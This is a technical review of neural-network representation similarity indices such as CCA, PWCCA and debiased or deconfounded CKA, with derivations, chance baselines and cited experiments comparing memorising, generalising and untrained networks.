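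The 2018 experiment compared shuffled labels only with true labels, so it could not separate the effect of the true classes' regularities from the effect of training on different labels. A useful control would train some networks on one shuffle and some on another. If pairs trained on the same shuffle were no more similar than pairs trained on different shuffles, even by an index known to detect small shared subspaces, this would strengthen the case that each network organises its memories separately.

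Neither the similarity experiment nor the output comparisons by Gu and Tresp and by Attri and Guth included an MLP. The ablation study did, but it used different data for the MLP than for the CNNs and removed units from different parts of the network, so the steepness of the MLP and CNN curves can't be compared. The pattern that Morcos and colleagues found may not hold for MLPs. The labels hardly affect the first layer of a CNN because each filter covers only a small patch, which carries little information about the class. A first-layer unit in an MLP receives the whole image, which carries more, so the layers of memorising and generalising MLPs could begin to differ earlier.

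## The layer-matching test that established CKA

The 2018 result rests on PWCCA, one of the CCA family of indices. Within a year, Kornblith and colleagues had cast doubt on that family by proving a theorem about very wide layers and proposing a test that CKA passed on convolutional networks and the CCA indices failed. CKA then spread quickly. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, call it the de facto standard in machine learning.

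### Why very wide layers defeat CCA

The theorem applies to any index $s(X,Z)$ that is invariant to invertible linear maps of $X$. Let $X$ and $Y$ be activation matrices for $n$ inputs and $p$ units, both of rank $n$, which requires $p\ge n$. Then $s(X,Z)=s(Y,Z)$ for every third layer $Z$.

The proof constructs a map that turns one layer into the other. The $n$ rows of $X$ are linearly independent, so adding $p-n$ further rows orthogonal to them can give a square invertible matrix $X'$. The same step turns $Y$ into $Y'$. The matrix $A=X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible and satisfies $X'A=Y'$, and the top $n$ rows give $XA=Y$. By invariance, $s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z)$. Centring lowers the highest possible rank to $n-1$, but the same construction works for two centred layers of that rank.

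Suppose a layer of three units places three images at $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, all equally far apart. Another layer places them at $(1,0,0)$, $(1,0.1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, so the first two nearly coincide. The first layer's activation matrix is the identity, so multiplying it by the second layer's matrix gives the second layer's activations. Since the second matrix is invertible, the index must treat the two layers as the same.

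If two layers each have at least as many neurons as there are images, every canonical correlation between them is 1, even if one layer contains random numbers. To compare the widest convolutional layers, CCA would therefore need more images than the networks were trained on, which Kornblith and colleagues consider unnatural.

The loss of resolution starts well before $p$ reaches $n$. A subspace of $p_2$ dimensions captures on average a share $p_2/(n-1)$ of an unrelated direction. The average squared CCA score of two unrelated layers is therefore $p_2/(n-1)$, where $p_2$ is the number of columns in the wider layer. A first layer with 16 filters on a 32-by-32 grid has 16,384 columns. On the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it would score about 0.33 against an unrelated layer of equal or smaller width. Two unrelated layers with 2,304 columns each would score only 0.05.

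The 2018 experiment largely avoided this problem. It averaged each filter's output over all positions, which left at most 512 columns for 50,000 images, so the theorem does not apply.

### CKA as a weighted sum of overlaps

CKA avoids the theorem because it weights overlaps by variance. The weights follow from writing each Gram matrix as a sum over its principal directions:

$$XX^{\mathsf T}=\sum_i \lambda^X_i\,\mathbf u^X_i(\mathbf u^X_i)^{\mathsf T},\qquad YY^{\mathsf T}=\sum_j \lambda^Y_j\,\mathbf u^Y_j(\mathbf u^Y_j)^{\mathsf T}.$$

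The numerator of linear CKA is the trace of the product of these two Gram matrices. Expanding the product gives one term for each pair of directions, one from each matrix. The trace of each term is the squared inner product of the two directions, which measures their overlap, times their variances. The denominator is the product of the Frobenius norms of the two matrices, where $\|XX^{\mathsf T}\|_F^2=\sum_i(\lambda^X_i)^2$. Linear CKA is therefore the weighted sum $\sum_{i,j}s_i\,t_j\,o_{ij}$, where $o_{ij}$ is the overlap of directions $i$ and $j$, and $s_i$ and $t_j$ are the variances along them, each divided by the norm of its Gram matrix.

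Linear regression of $X$ on $Y$ lies between CCA and CKA, because it weights the overlaps by the variances of $X$ only. Kornblith and colleagues also show that a regularised form of CCA, suitably normalised, moves continuously from CCA to CKA as the regularisation grows.

If two layers each have variance 9 along a shared direction and variance 1 along an unshared one, their CKA is $81/82\approx0.99$. Two networks could therefore store completely different label-specific information in weak directions with hardly any effect on the score.

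### Matching layers across ten networks

The test uses pairs of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. It matches each layer of one network to the most similar layer of the other. A match is correct if the two layers occupy the same position.

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten such CNNs on CIFAR-10, with an average accuracy of 89.4%. Each had eight convolutional layers of 16 to 64 filters, a layer that averages each filter's output over all positions, and an output layer. They left the output layer out of the test, so each match had nine candidates and guessing would succeed 11.1% of the time. Ten networks form 90 ordered pairs, and matching nine layers in each pair gives 810 matches.

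| Index | Correct matches (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA, $\sigma$ at 0.8 of the median distance | 99.3 |
| RBF CKA, $\sigma$ at 0.4 of the median distance | 99.1 |
| RBF CKA, $\sigma$ at 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 |
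| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 |

Linear CKA made about six errors in 810 matches, while PWCCA did no better than guessing. Mean CCA did much worse than guessing, so its errors must be systematic, probably because wide layers get inflated scores. Kornblith and colleagues varied the SVCCA threshold between 50% and 99% of the variance, but this did not help. Linear HSIC lacks CKA's normalisation, so layers with large activations can score highest against every layer.

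The ranking of the indices does not hold for every architecture. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten Transformers they had trained to translate English into German. They examined a part of the network with 12 sublayers of equal width, comparing activations on 75,804 word tokens. All the indices did far better than the 8.3% expected from guessing. On the raw output of each sublayer, PWCCA matched 96.1% correctly, mean CCA 94.9% and linear CKA 86.0%. CCA's failure on CNNs is therefore probably related to their wide layers of unequal size.

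In the Transformers, each sublayer contains a step that rescales every unit separately. This rescaling is an invertible linear map, which cannot change CCA, so mean CCA matched 85.3% of sublayers both before and after the step. Linear CKA matched 78.6% before it and 95.6% after. The scale of individual units thus helps to identify a layer, which supports the argument that a similarity measure should not ignore it.

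### What a correct match establishes

A similarity index passes the test if it matches layers at the same depth in networks that differ only in their random initialisation. The test is useful because an index that confuses the second layer with the seventh cannot show at which depth memorising and generalising networks begin to differ.

However, an index can match layers without measuring anything the networks have learned. The nine flattened layers of the test network fall into five groups by number of columns. An index that compared only these numbers and guessed within each group would match five of the nine layers on average (56%), which is better than linear regression. CKA does much better, but other properties that change steadily with depth, such as the size of the image region that influences a unit, might help it match layers even without any similarity in what they compute.

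The test also depends only on which score is highest. Squaring every CKA value would leave the accuracy at 99.3%, so the result does not show what a difference between 0.6 and 0.8 means. All ten networks learned the true labels, so Kornblith and colleagues did not test whether CKA can distinguish networks with different training histories, as it must in a comparison of memorising and generalising networks.

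A correct match does not show that two layers compute in the same way, because networks that rely on different cues can still arrange the images similarly at each depth.

### Plain, residual and untrained networks

Kornblith and colleagues next used linear CKA on networks whose layers do not correspond one to one. They compared plain CNNs of 10 and 18 layers with each other and with residual networks of 14 and 32 layers. In each pair, similar layers appeared in the same order in both networks, as if the deeper network had gained new layers between the old ones. When they compared a 10-layer plain network with a 14-layer residual network, neither linear regression nor any of the CCA indices showed a meaningful correspondence.

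This evidence is weaker than the ten-network test because nobody knows which layers ought to match. The comparison also depends on where the activations are recorded. In a 62-layer residual network, activations recorded just after a skip connection rejoins the main path resembled one another, while those from inside the blocks did not.

In one case, a separate measurement supported CKA. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a plain CNN two, four or eight times. Accuracy was 94.1% for the original network and 95.0%, 93.2% and 91.9% for the successively deeper versions. In the deepest version, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one according to CKA. Probes fitted to each layer stopped improving less than halfway through that network, so the later layers added little that the probes could use.

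Untrained networks provide a control for the effect of the architecture and the images. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and compared them with untrained networks. Networks trained on the two datasets had similar early layers but less similar later ones. The similarity between trained and untrained networks was much lower, whichever dataset supplied the test images. Architecture and shared inputs therefore cannot account for all the similarity between trained networks in this experiment. But this control does not test whether CKA can distinguish networks trained on true labels from networks that memorised shuffled ones, because both are trained.

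### The directions that two networks share

A single CKA value doesn't show which directions two networks share. Kornblith and colleagues therefore took each principal direction $\mathbf u^X_i$ of one network and multiplied it by the other network's Gram matrix. The first network's Gram matrix only scales this direction, by the factor $\lambda^X_i$. If the other Gram matrix scales it by a similar factor and hardly turns it, the two networks share that direction.

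This held for the directions with the largest variance, but the shared subspace had far fewer dimensions than the layers had units. In the 64-unit penultimate layer, it had about ten, the same as the number of classes in CIFAR-10. A high CKA near the output may therefore largely reflect that the networks separate the ten classes, which any network that fits the labels must do.

Class separation is probably not the whole explanation. When Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA among the images of one class at a time and averaged the results, the values were similar to those for all images together. The networks' arrangements of images within a class were therefore also somewhat similar.

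### How much similarity arises by chance

A short calculation shows how much small samples inflate the CKA of unrelated layers. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain independent standard normal numbers, with $n$ rows and $p_1$ and $p_2$ columns. After centring, the inner product of a column of $X$ and a column of $Y$ averages zero, but its square averages $n-1$. There are $p_1p_2$ such products, so

$$\mathbb E\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2=p_1p_2\,(n-1).$$

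Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove an equivalent result without assuming normal distributions.

For the denominator, $\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2$ contains $p_1$ squares of squared column lengths, each averaging $(n-1)(n+1)$. It also contains $p_1(p_1-1)$ squared products of different columns, each averaging $n-1$. These add up to $p_1(n-1)(n+p_1)$, and the same holds for $Y$ with $p_2$. Dividing the averages gives

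$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{p_1}{n+p_1}\cdot\frac{p_2}{n+p_2}},$$

which equals $p/(p+n)$ for two layers of width $p$. With 4,096 units and 1,000 images this is $4096/5096\approx0.80$. The average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages, but the difference is small for large matrices. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite a formula with $n+1$ in place of $n$, which also gives 0.80.

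| Units in each layer | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 50,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 16,384 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

Murphy and colleagues checked the effect by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others of 10 to 250,000 columns. Uncorrected CKA rose with the number of columns, although the matrices were unrelated. The formula limits it to about 0.71 in this set-up, because chance similarity approaches 1 only when both matrices are wide.

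The inflation also affects layers that are truly related. Gröger and colleagues consider two layers that each combine a shared signal with independent noise. If signal and noise were equally strong, the layers' CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs. With a fixed number of inputs, the measured value approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues also trained CNNs with 4 to 4,096 filters per layer and found that wider networks were more similar to each other. As width increased, CKA approached 1 soonest in the early layers. Some of this rise could be finite-sample bias, because they used 10,000 test images and the early layers have the most columns when flattened. The size of the bias depends on how the variance is distributed within the layers.

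### Effective dimension and shuffled inputs

Trained layers are not random noise, and their variance is usually concentrated in relatively few directions. A permutation baseline takes this into account. One shuffles the rows of $Y$, so that each image in one layer is paired with a random image in the other, and recomputes the score. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all shuffles:

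$$\mathbb E_\pi\,\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(K)\,\mathrm{PR}(L)}}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}(K)=\frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,K)^2}{\|K\|_F^2}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $K$ and $L$ are the centred Gram matrices. The participation ratio $\mathrm{PR}$ measures effective dimension, and equals $k$ if the variance is spread equally over $k$ directions.

The formula follows from averaging $L$ over all shuffles. The diagonal entries of the average are all equal, and so are the off-diagonal entries. Each row still sums to zero, so the average is $\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,L}{n-1}H$, where $H$ is the centring matrix. Its inner product with $K$ is $\mathrm{tr}\,K\,\mathrm{tr}\,L/(n-1)$, and dividing by $\|K\|_F\|L\|_F$ gives the result. For Gaussian noise the participation ratio is about $p(n-1)/(n+p)$, so the formula again gives about $p/(p+n)$.

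A layer of 4,096 units thus has a chance level of 0.80 on 1,000 images only if its variance is spread evenly. Two layers with an effective dimension of 20 have a chance level of about 0.02, however many units they contain. The 2018 ablation study suggested that memorising networks use more directions than generalising ones. If their effective dimension is higher, their chance similarity will be higher too, and uncorrected CKA will overstate how similar memorising networks are to each other, compared with generalising ones.

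Murphy and colleagues observed the effect when they compared the layers of a CNN with brain scans recorded in response to the same 720 images. Shuffling the brain data lowered uncorrected CKA only slightly. They suggested that CKA was responding to some general structure of brain activity. The formula explains the result more simply, because the average score after shuffling depends only on the two effective dimensions and the number of images.

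### Removing the bias

The bias comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. An off-diagonal entry can be positive or negative, so in unrelated layers the products $K_{ij}L_{ij}$ tend to cancel. A diagonal entry is the squared length of one input's activations, which is never negative, so the products $K_{ii}L_{ii}$ add up even if the layers are unrelated.

Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero before comparing the matrices. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the uncentred Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and $\mathbf 1$ a column of ones. The corrected estimate of HSIC is

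$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2\,\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1}{n-2}\right].$$

The last two terms account for centring without reintroducing the diagonal. Debiased CKA uses this estimate in the numerator and in both factors of the denominator. It can be slightly negative.

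Shi and colleagues prove that the debiased score averages exactly zero over all shuffles, with variance $2/(n(n-3))$, provided both corrected self-similarities are positive. For 1,000 images the standard deviation is about 0.0014, so a debiased score of 0.05 is far outside the range of chance. In the brain data, Murphy and colleagues found debiased scores of about zero for shuffled responses. They needed the correction to recover the known pattern, in which early visual areas resemble the lower layers of a CNN and later areas resemble the upper ones.

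Chun and colleagues point out that the correction makes each HSIC estimate unbiased, but not their ratio. The correction also assumes that researchers have recorded every unit. If they record a different random sample of 100 units from each of two identical layers with an effective dimension of 100, debiased CKA will be near 0.5 instead of 1. Researchers can avoid this problem in artificial networks by recording every unit, but it matters when they sample filters or positions to save memory.

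Shuffling can correct indices that have no debiased version, including PWCCA. Gröger and colleagues compute the index for 200 shuffles and choose a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated layers would exceed at most 5% of the time. They then rescale the observed score $s$ to $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$ and set negative values to zero. A CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25. For CKA, the rescaled scores closely match those of the debiased version.

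Many studies report only the highest score among all pairs of layers. This adds a further bias because deeper networks have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues therefore recompute the maximum in each shuffle. This procedure removed most of the CKA evidence that more capable vision and language models grow more alike. Shi and colleagues dispute that conclusion because the threshold tends to follow the layers with the largest effective dimension, which need not be the layers with the highest observed score. In one family of language models, the calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Debiased CKA avoids this problem because its chance level is zero for every pair of layers.

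For comparing memorising and generalising networks, the safest of these options is debiased CKA between layers chosen in advance. A score of zero means that the layers are no more alike than if their images had been paired at random. Two networks that process the same images can score above zero simply because both preserve some of the similarities between the images, so a positive score is not by itself evidence that the networks learned anything in common.

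## High CKA between generalising, memorising and untrained networks

Shared input images can add a lot to the similarity between two layers. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compared a network trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels with one trained on random labels and one that was untrained, and found relatively high CKA between their early layers. The 2018 experiment had already found that generalising and memorising CNNs have similar early layers. The untrained network's similarity to the other two is harder to explain, since it has learned nothing.

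### Three networks of the same design

All three networks had eight convolutional layers and a fully connected output layer. The first two convolutional layers used 7 by 7 filters and the rest used 3 by 3 filters. Davari and colleagues list 16 filters for each of the first two layers, rising to 64 near the top, but their list has only seven entries for the eight layers. They trained the generalising and memorising networks for 100 passes over the data with the same optimiser settings, and repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

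Davari and colleagues compared the generalising network with the memorising and untrained networks at each convolutional layer. They report the scores only in a graph. They estimated CKA from small batches of images with the unbiased HSIC estimate, so finite-sample bias is unlikely to explain the high scores. Shared initial weights do not explain them either, because in a closer look at the first two layers, the scores were high whether the networks had started from the same random weights or from different ones.

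The filters themselves differed drastically between the three networks in both of these layers. This is weak evidence against CKA, because CKA is invariant to rotation, and a rotation can turn one set of filters into another that looks nothing like it.

Davari and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the first two layers, using the true labels, and measured how well the probes classified the test images. They concluded that layers can have high CKA without being similarly useful for the task. A high score in the early layers therefore does not show that a memorising network has learned the same useful features as a generalising one.

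Davari and colleagues do not report how many of the random labels the memorising network fitted, and a network this small may not have fitted them all. They also compared the memorising network only with the generalising one, so they cannot say whether it was closer to the untrained network or to a second memorising network.

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks are much more similar to each other than to untrained networks. The two results are compatible if, in the early layers, an untrained network scores high against a trained one but still lower than a second trained network would. A CKA value of 0.8 in an early layer, for example, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what an untrained network scores there.

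### Why random filters preserve similarity

A short calculation shows why an untrained layer can resemble a trained one. Let $X_0$ contain the pixel values of $n$ images, one image per row, and let $W$ be a matrix of independent random weights for $p$ units, with mean zero and variance $1/p$. Before the non-linear step, the layer's Gram matrix is

$$K = X_0WW^{\mathsf T}X_0^{\mathsf T},\qquad \mathbb E\,K = X_0X_0^{\mathsf T},$$

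because the average of $WW^{\mathsf T}$ is the identity. On average, the untrained layer reproduces the inner products between the images' pixels. In a wide layer, the actual Gram matrix is close to this average, so two untrained layers with unrelated weights resemble the pixels and therefore each other.

In a convolutional layer, the average is a sum of inner products between image patches. Each pixel counts once for every filter position that covers it, so only pixels near the border count for less. Setting negative values to zero distorts the inner products, but images that were alike tend to stay alike. These distortions build up from layer to layer, so the effect should be strongest near the input.

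Like an untrained layer, a trained early layer keeps much of the pixel similarity between images, whatever labels it was trained on. The three networks can therefore have high CKA in their early layers without having learned anything in common, as long as they are compared on the same images.

### One strong feature in common

The earlier pair of layers with a CKA of 81/82 shows how a shared feature can hide a difference in what two layers encode about the task. In a concrete version, eight images cover every combination of three features, each with the value 1 or −1. Feature $s$ is brightness, $u$ is the true class and $v$ is the shuffled label. The generalising layer is $X=[3s,\,u]$ and the memorising layer is $Y=[3s,\,v]$. Both layers contain brightness at scale 3, and each has one task feature at scale 1 that the other lacks.

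The three features have mean zero, squared length 8 and inner products of zero with one another, so

$$X^{\mathsf T}Y=\begin{pmatrix}72&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^{\mathsf T}X=Y^{\mathsf T}Y=\begin{pmatrix}72&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix},$$

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{72^2}{72^2+8^2}=\frac{81}{82}\approx 0.99 .$$

A probe on the generalising layer can predict the true class without error. No probe of any kind on the memorising layer can do better than guessing, because each combination of brightness and shuffled label occurs in one image from each class.

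An untrained layer that consists only of $3s$ has a CKA of $\sqrt{81/82}\approx0.994$ with either trained layer, slightly higher than the CKA between the two trained layers. If the shared feature has strength $a$ instead of 3, the CKA between the trained layers is $a^4/(a^4+1)$. This rises from 0.50 at $a=1$ to 0.94 at $a=2$, because doubling a shared feature's strength multiplies its weight in the sum by 16.

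Debiasing cannot correct this, because the layers really do have brightness in common. If the eight images stood for a large dataset with the same proportions, the debiased score would also approach 81/82. Other indices are more sensitive to the missing features. Mean CCA is 0.5, because one canonical correlation is 1 and the other is 0, and PWCCA is 0.75. The normalised squared Procrustes distance is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2.

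### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, treat the similarity of the inputs as a confounder, a common cause that makes two layers look related. Their correction subtracts it from each Gram matrix before computing CKA. With $K^0$ as the Gram matrix of the pixels and $K$ as that of a layer, they take

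$$dK = K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(K^0_{ij})^2},$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the coefficient that leaves the smallest remainder. The remainder can have negative eigenvalues, which no Gram matrix has, so they delete that part and rescale the rest. They then compute CKA between the two corrected matrices.

In the eight-image example, the generalising layer has the Gram matrix $9ss^{\mathsf T}+uu^{\mathsf T}$. If the pixels reflect only brightness, $K^0$ is a multiple of $ss^{\mathsf T}$ and the correction removes exactly the first term. This leaves $uu^{\mathsf T}$ in the generalising layer and $vv^{\mathsf T}$ in the other, so the score drops from 0.99 to 0.

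The result changes if the pixels contain all three features at the strengths 3, 1 and 1, and each layer merely drops one of the weak ones. A single coefficient then has to fit brightness and labels together. It comes to $82/83$ and leaves

$$dK=\tfrac{1}{83}\left(9ss^{\mathsf T}+uu^{\mathsf T}-82\,vv^{\mathsf T}\right)$$

for the generalising layer. Deleting the negative term leaves a multiple of the original Gram matrix. The same happens in the other layer, so the corrected score is again 81/82. If the weak features have at most half as much variance in the pixels as in the layers, the corrected score is 0. The method thus works best when the layers have amplified what matters for the task, as one would expect from training.

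Cui and colleagues illustrated the problem with the first layer of an 18-layer ResNet and 20 CIFAR-10 test images. They made two random networks by adding different strong noise to every weight of a network trained on ImageNet. This pair had a CKA of 0.99. The ImageNet network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they should share many low-level features. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. Finite-sample bias may have raised all four numbers, given so few images and an uncorrected HSIC estimate, but it does not obviously explain why the order reversed.

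In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared each of 50 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with the ImageNet network. For a baseline, they generated 50 random networks, in one version by adding noise to the ImageNet weights and in another by shuffling the weights within each layer. They counted a trained pair as detected if it scored significantly higher than the random pairs. The table gives the percentage of trained pairs detected in each block of two or three layers.

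| Block | CKA, noisy weights | CKA, shuffled weights | Corrected CKA, noisy weights | Corrected CKA, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 28 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction makes the greatest difference in the third and fourth blocks, and neither version detects much in the blocks above. Cui and colleagues suspect that the upper layers of networks trained on different classes really do differ. They also admit that subtracting a multiple of the pixel similarity may be too crude for deep layers, where the input's effect may no longer be additive. Subtracting the previous layer's similarity helps there, but it also removes what both networks learned in earlier layers.

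The corrected index still passes a version of the layer-matching test. In five ResNets that differed only in their random initialisation, each layer was most similar to its counterpart. But when Cui and colleagues used the index to predict differences in accuracy on distorted images, the correction raised the average rank correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145. None of their networks learned shuffled labels, so it remains unclear whether the correction would distinguish Davari and colleagues' memorising network from the generalising one.

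### Moving some of the points

CKA can also be low for layers that serve the next layer equally well. Davari and colleagues prove this for a simple change to a layer. Take a centred layer $X$, leave a share $\rho$ of its points where they are, and move all the others by a distance $c$ in one direction. Call the points that stay $S$, their mean $m_S$ and the altered layer $X_c$. Then

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}(X,X_c)=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|m_S\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)},$$

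where $\mathbb E\,\|x\|^2$ is the average squared length of the points and $\mathrm{PR}$ is the participation ratio, the measure of effective dimension used in the permutation baseline.

The formula is easier to understand by following what happens to the Gram matrix. As $c$ grows, the gap between the two groups outweighs everything else in $X_c$. After centring, its Gram matrix approaches a multiple of $gg^{\mathsf T}$, where $g$ has the value $-(1-\rho)$ for each point that stayed and $\rho$ for each point that moved. CKA then depends only on how strongly the original layer already separated these two groups:

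$$\mathrm{CKA}\to\frac{g^{\mathsf T}XX^{\mathsf T}g}{\|g\|^2\,\|XX^{\mathsf T}\|_F}.$$

Here $\|g\|^2=n\rho(1-\rho)$, and because $X$ is centred, $\|X^{\mathsf T}g\|^2=n^2\rho^2\|m_S\|^2$. Since $\|XX^{\mathsf T}\|_F=n\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)}$, the theorem follows. The direction of the movement has dropped out.

In the extreme case, a single outlier can bring CKA close to zero. Suppose a layer represents 10,000 images with an effective dimension of 20, and one image of average length moves far away. CKA between the old and the new layer approaches $\sqrt{20}/9999$, or about 0.0004, even though the other 9,999 images keep their relative positions. The units in the next layer still receive exactly the same input if their weights are all orthogonal to the direction of the movement.

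Davari and colleagues also show that moving points a moderate distance is enough to lower CKA sharply. They drew 10,000 points from each of two unit cubes in 1,000 dimensions, with centres 1.1 apart, and moved the second cube in a random direction. Linear CKA between the original and the altered points soon fell below 0.2. By the theorem, its limit as the shift grows is about 0.11. The cubes' covariances imply that a shift of about 11 is enough to bring linear CKA below 0.2. This shift is smaller than the typical distance of 13 between two points in the same cube. RBF CKA dropped too, except at a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, where it depends only on close neighbours.

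The same happened with real activations. A linear classifier fitted to the last hidden layer of a CNN trained on CIFAR-10 got about 91% of 10,000 training images right. Moving the activations of one class at a time, without crossing the classifier's boundaries, made CKA fall quickly towards zero, though a single linear classifier could still separate the classes in both versions of the layer with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's activations had the same effect, but only over a much greater distance.

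### Changing the scores while keeping the accuracy

In these tests, Davari and colleagues moved the points by hand. They next asked whether training could alter the CKA values inside a network without harming its performance. Starting from a trained network $f$, they continued training a copy $f'$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{distill}}(f,f')+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\left(M_{ij}-T_{ij}\right).$$

The first term penalises changes in the network's outputs. In the second, $M_{ij}$ is the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$ of the copy, and $T_{ij}$ is the value the researchers wanted it to have. They lowered $\lambda$ whenever accuracy on held-out images fell too far and raised it otherwise. The table gives test accuracy in percent. A Vision Transformer is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

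| Network | Before | First and last layer made similar | All layers made similar | All layers made dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, linear CKA | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| CNN, RBF CKA | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Vision Transformer | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

Copies whose layers were made similar lost at most half a percentage point of accuracy, while copies whose layers were all made dissimilar lost more in two of the three cases. On CIFAR-10 images with added distortions such as blur or noise, the CNN's average accuracy was 66.0% before its linear CKA values were changed and between 65.5% and 66.0% afterwards. Davari and colleagues also trained the CNN so that its table of CKA values looked like a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%.

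Davari and colleagues then revisited an earlier finding that very wide networks often contain a large block of layers that all resemble one another. Some researchers had used this finding to draw conclusions about such networks. They trained 34-layer ResNets of two, four and five times the normal width to reproduce the CKA values of the narrow version. The blocks disappeared, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

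In the copy of the CNN with all layers made similar, a plot of the last hidden layer shows that part of one class had moved away from the other images, which may be how the network reached its target. The theorem describes this kind of movement, although nobody had prescribed it as the solution.

These experiments show that a network's performance does not determine whether its CKA values are high or low. They are less informative about networks trained in the ordinary way, which are not optimised to produce particular CKA values. The comparisons are also between layers of the same network, so they do not directly test whether CKA can distinguish a memorising network from a generalising one. A defender of CKA could also argue that the altered networks did arrange the images differently, and that CKA measured this correctly.

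### Categories as a source of similarity

In layers near the output, the classes can dominate CKA scores. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a paper listed on the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) 2026 website, argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images. Its results won both tracks of a competition run by Re-Align's *ICLR 2026 Workshop on Representational Alignment*. After a light review, Re-Align accepted five of the seven competition reports it received, so the evidence has had less scrutiny than a full conference paper would.

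The argument splits a layer into two parts, $X=M+W$. Each row of $M$ is the mean of that image's class, and $W$ holds the deviations from it. The centred Gram matrix becomes

$$H\left(MM^{\mathsf T}+MW^{\mathsf T}+WM^{\mathsf T}+WW^{\mathsf T}\right)H.$$

The first term dominates when the classes lie far apart. If all images come from one class, every row of $M$ is the same, so centring removes $M$ and leaves only $HWW^{\mathsf T}H$.

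Suppose two networks each place ten equally large classes at equal distances from one another. The class means then produce the same Gram matrix in both, up to scale, however the networks arrived at them. Let half of each layer's variance lie between the classes, spread evenly over nine directions, and the other half within them, spread over 100 directions that the networks do not share. CKA is

$$\frac{9\,(0.5/9)^2}{9\,(0.5/9)^2+100\,(0.5/100)^2}\approx0.92,$$

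although half of the variance is unrelated. Within a single class, CKA would be 0.

The competition tested this idea with a pool of about 141 vision models. In one track, Re-Align asked entrants to choose 1,000 images on which the models disagreed as much as possible, and scored disagreement as one minus the average CKA between pairs of models. The winning entry, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, used only images of dogs and their wild relatives. It chose from 6,250 ImageNet validation images covering 118 breeds and seven wild species or types. It scored 0.5544, an average CKA of about 0.45.

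That score does not isolate the effect of removing categories. The entrants ranked the dog images by how much 25 of the models disagreed about them, then searched for the best combination of 1,000. They do not report a score for randomly chosen dogs, or for mixed images selected with equal effort. The breeds are also separate ImageNet classes, so models trained on ImageNet have learned to tell them apart. *Dogs aren't Cars* therefore goes too far in stating that the restriction removes the categorical signal entirely.

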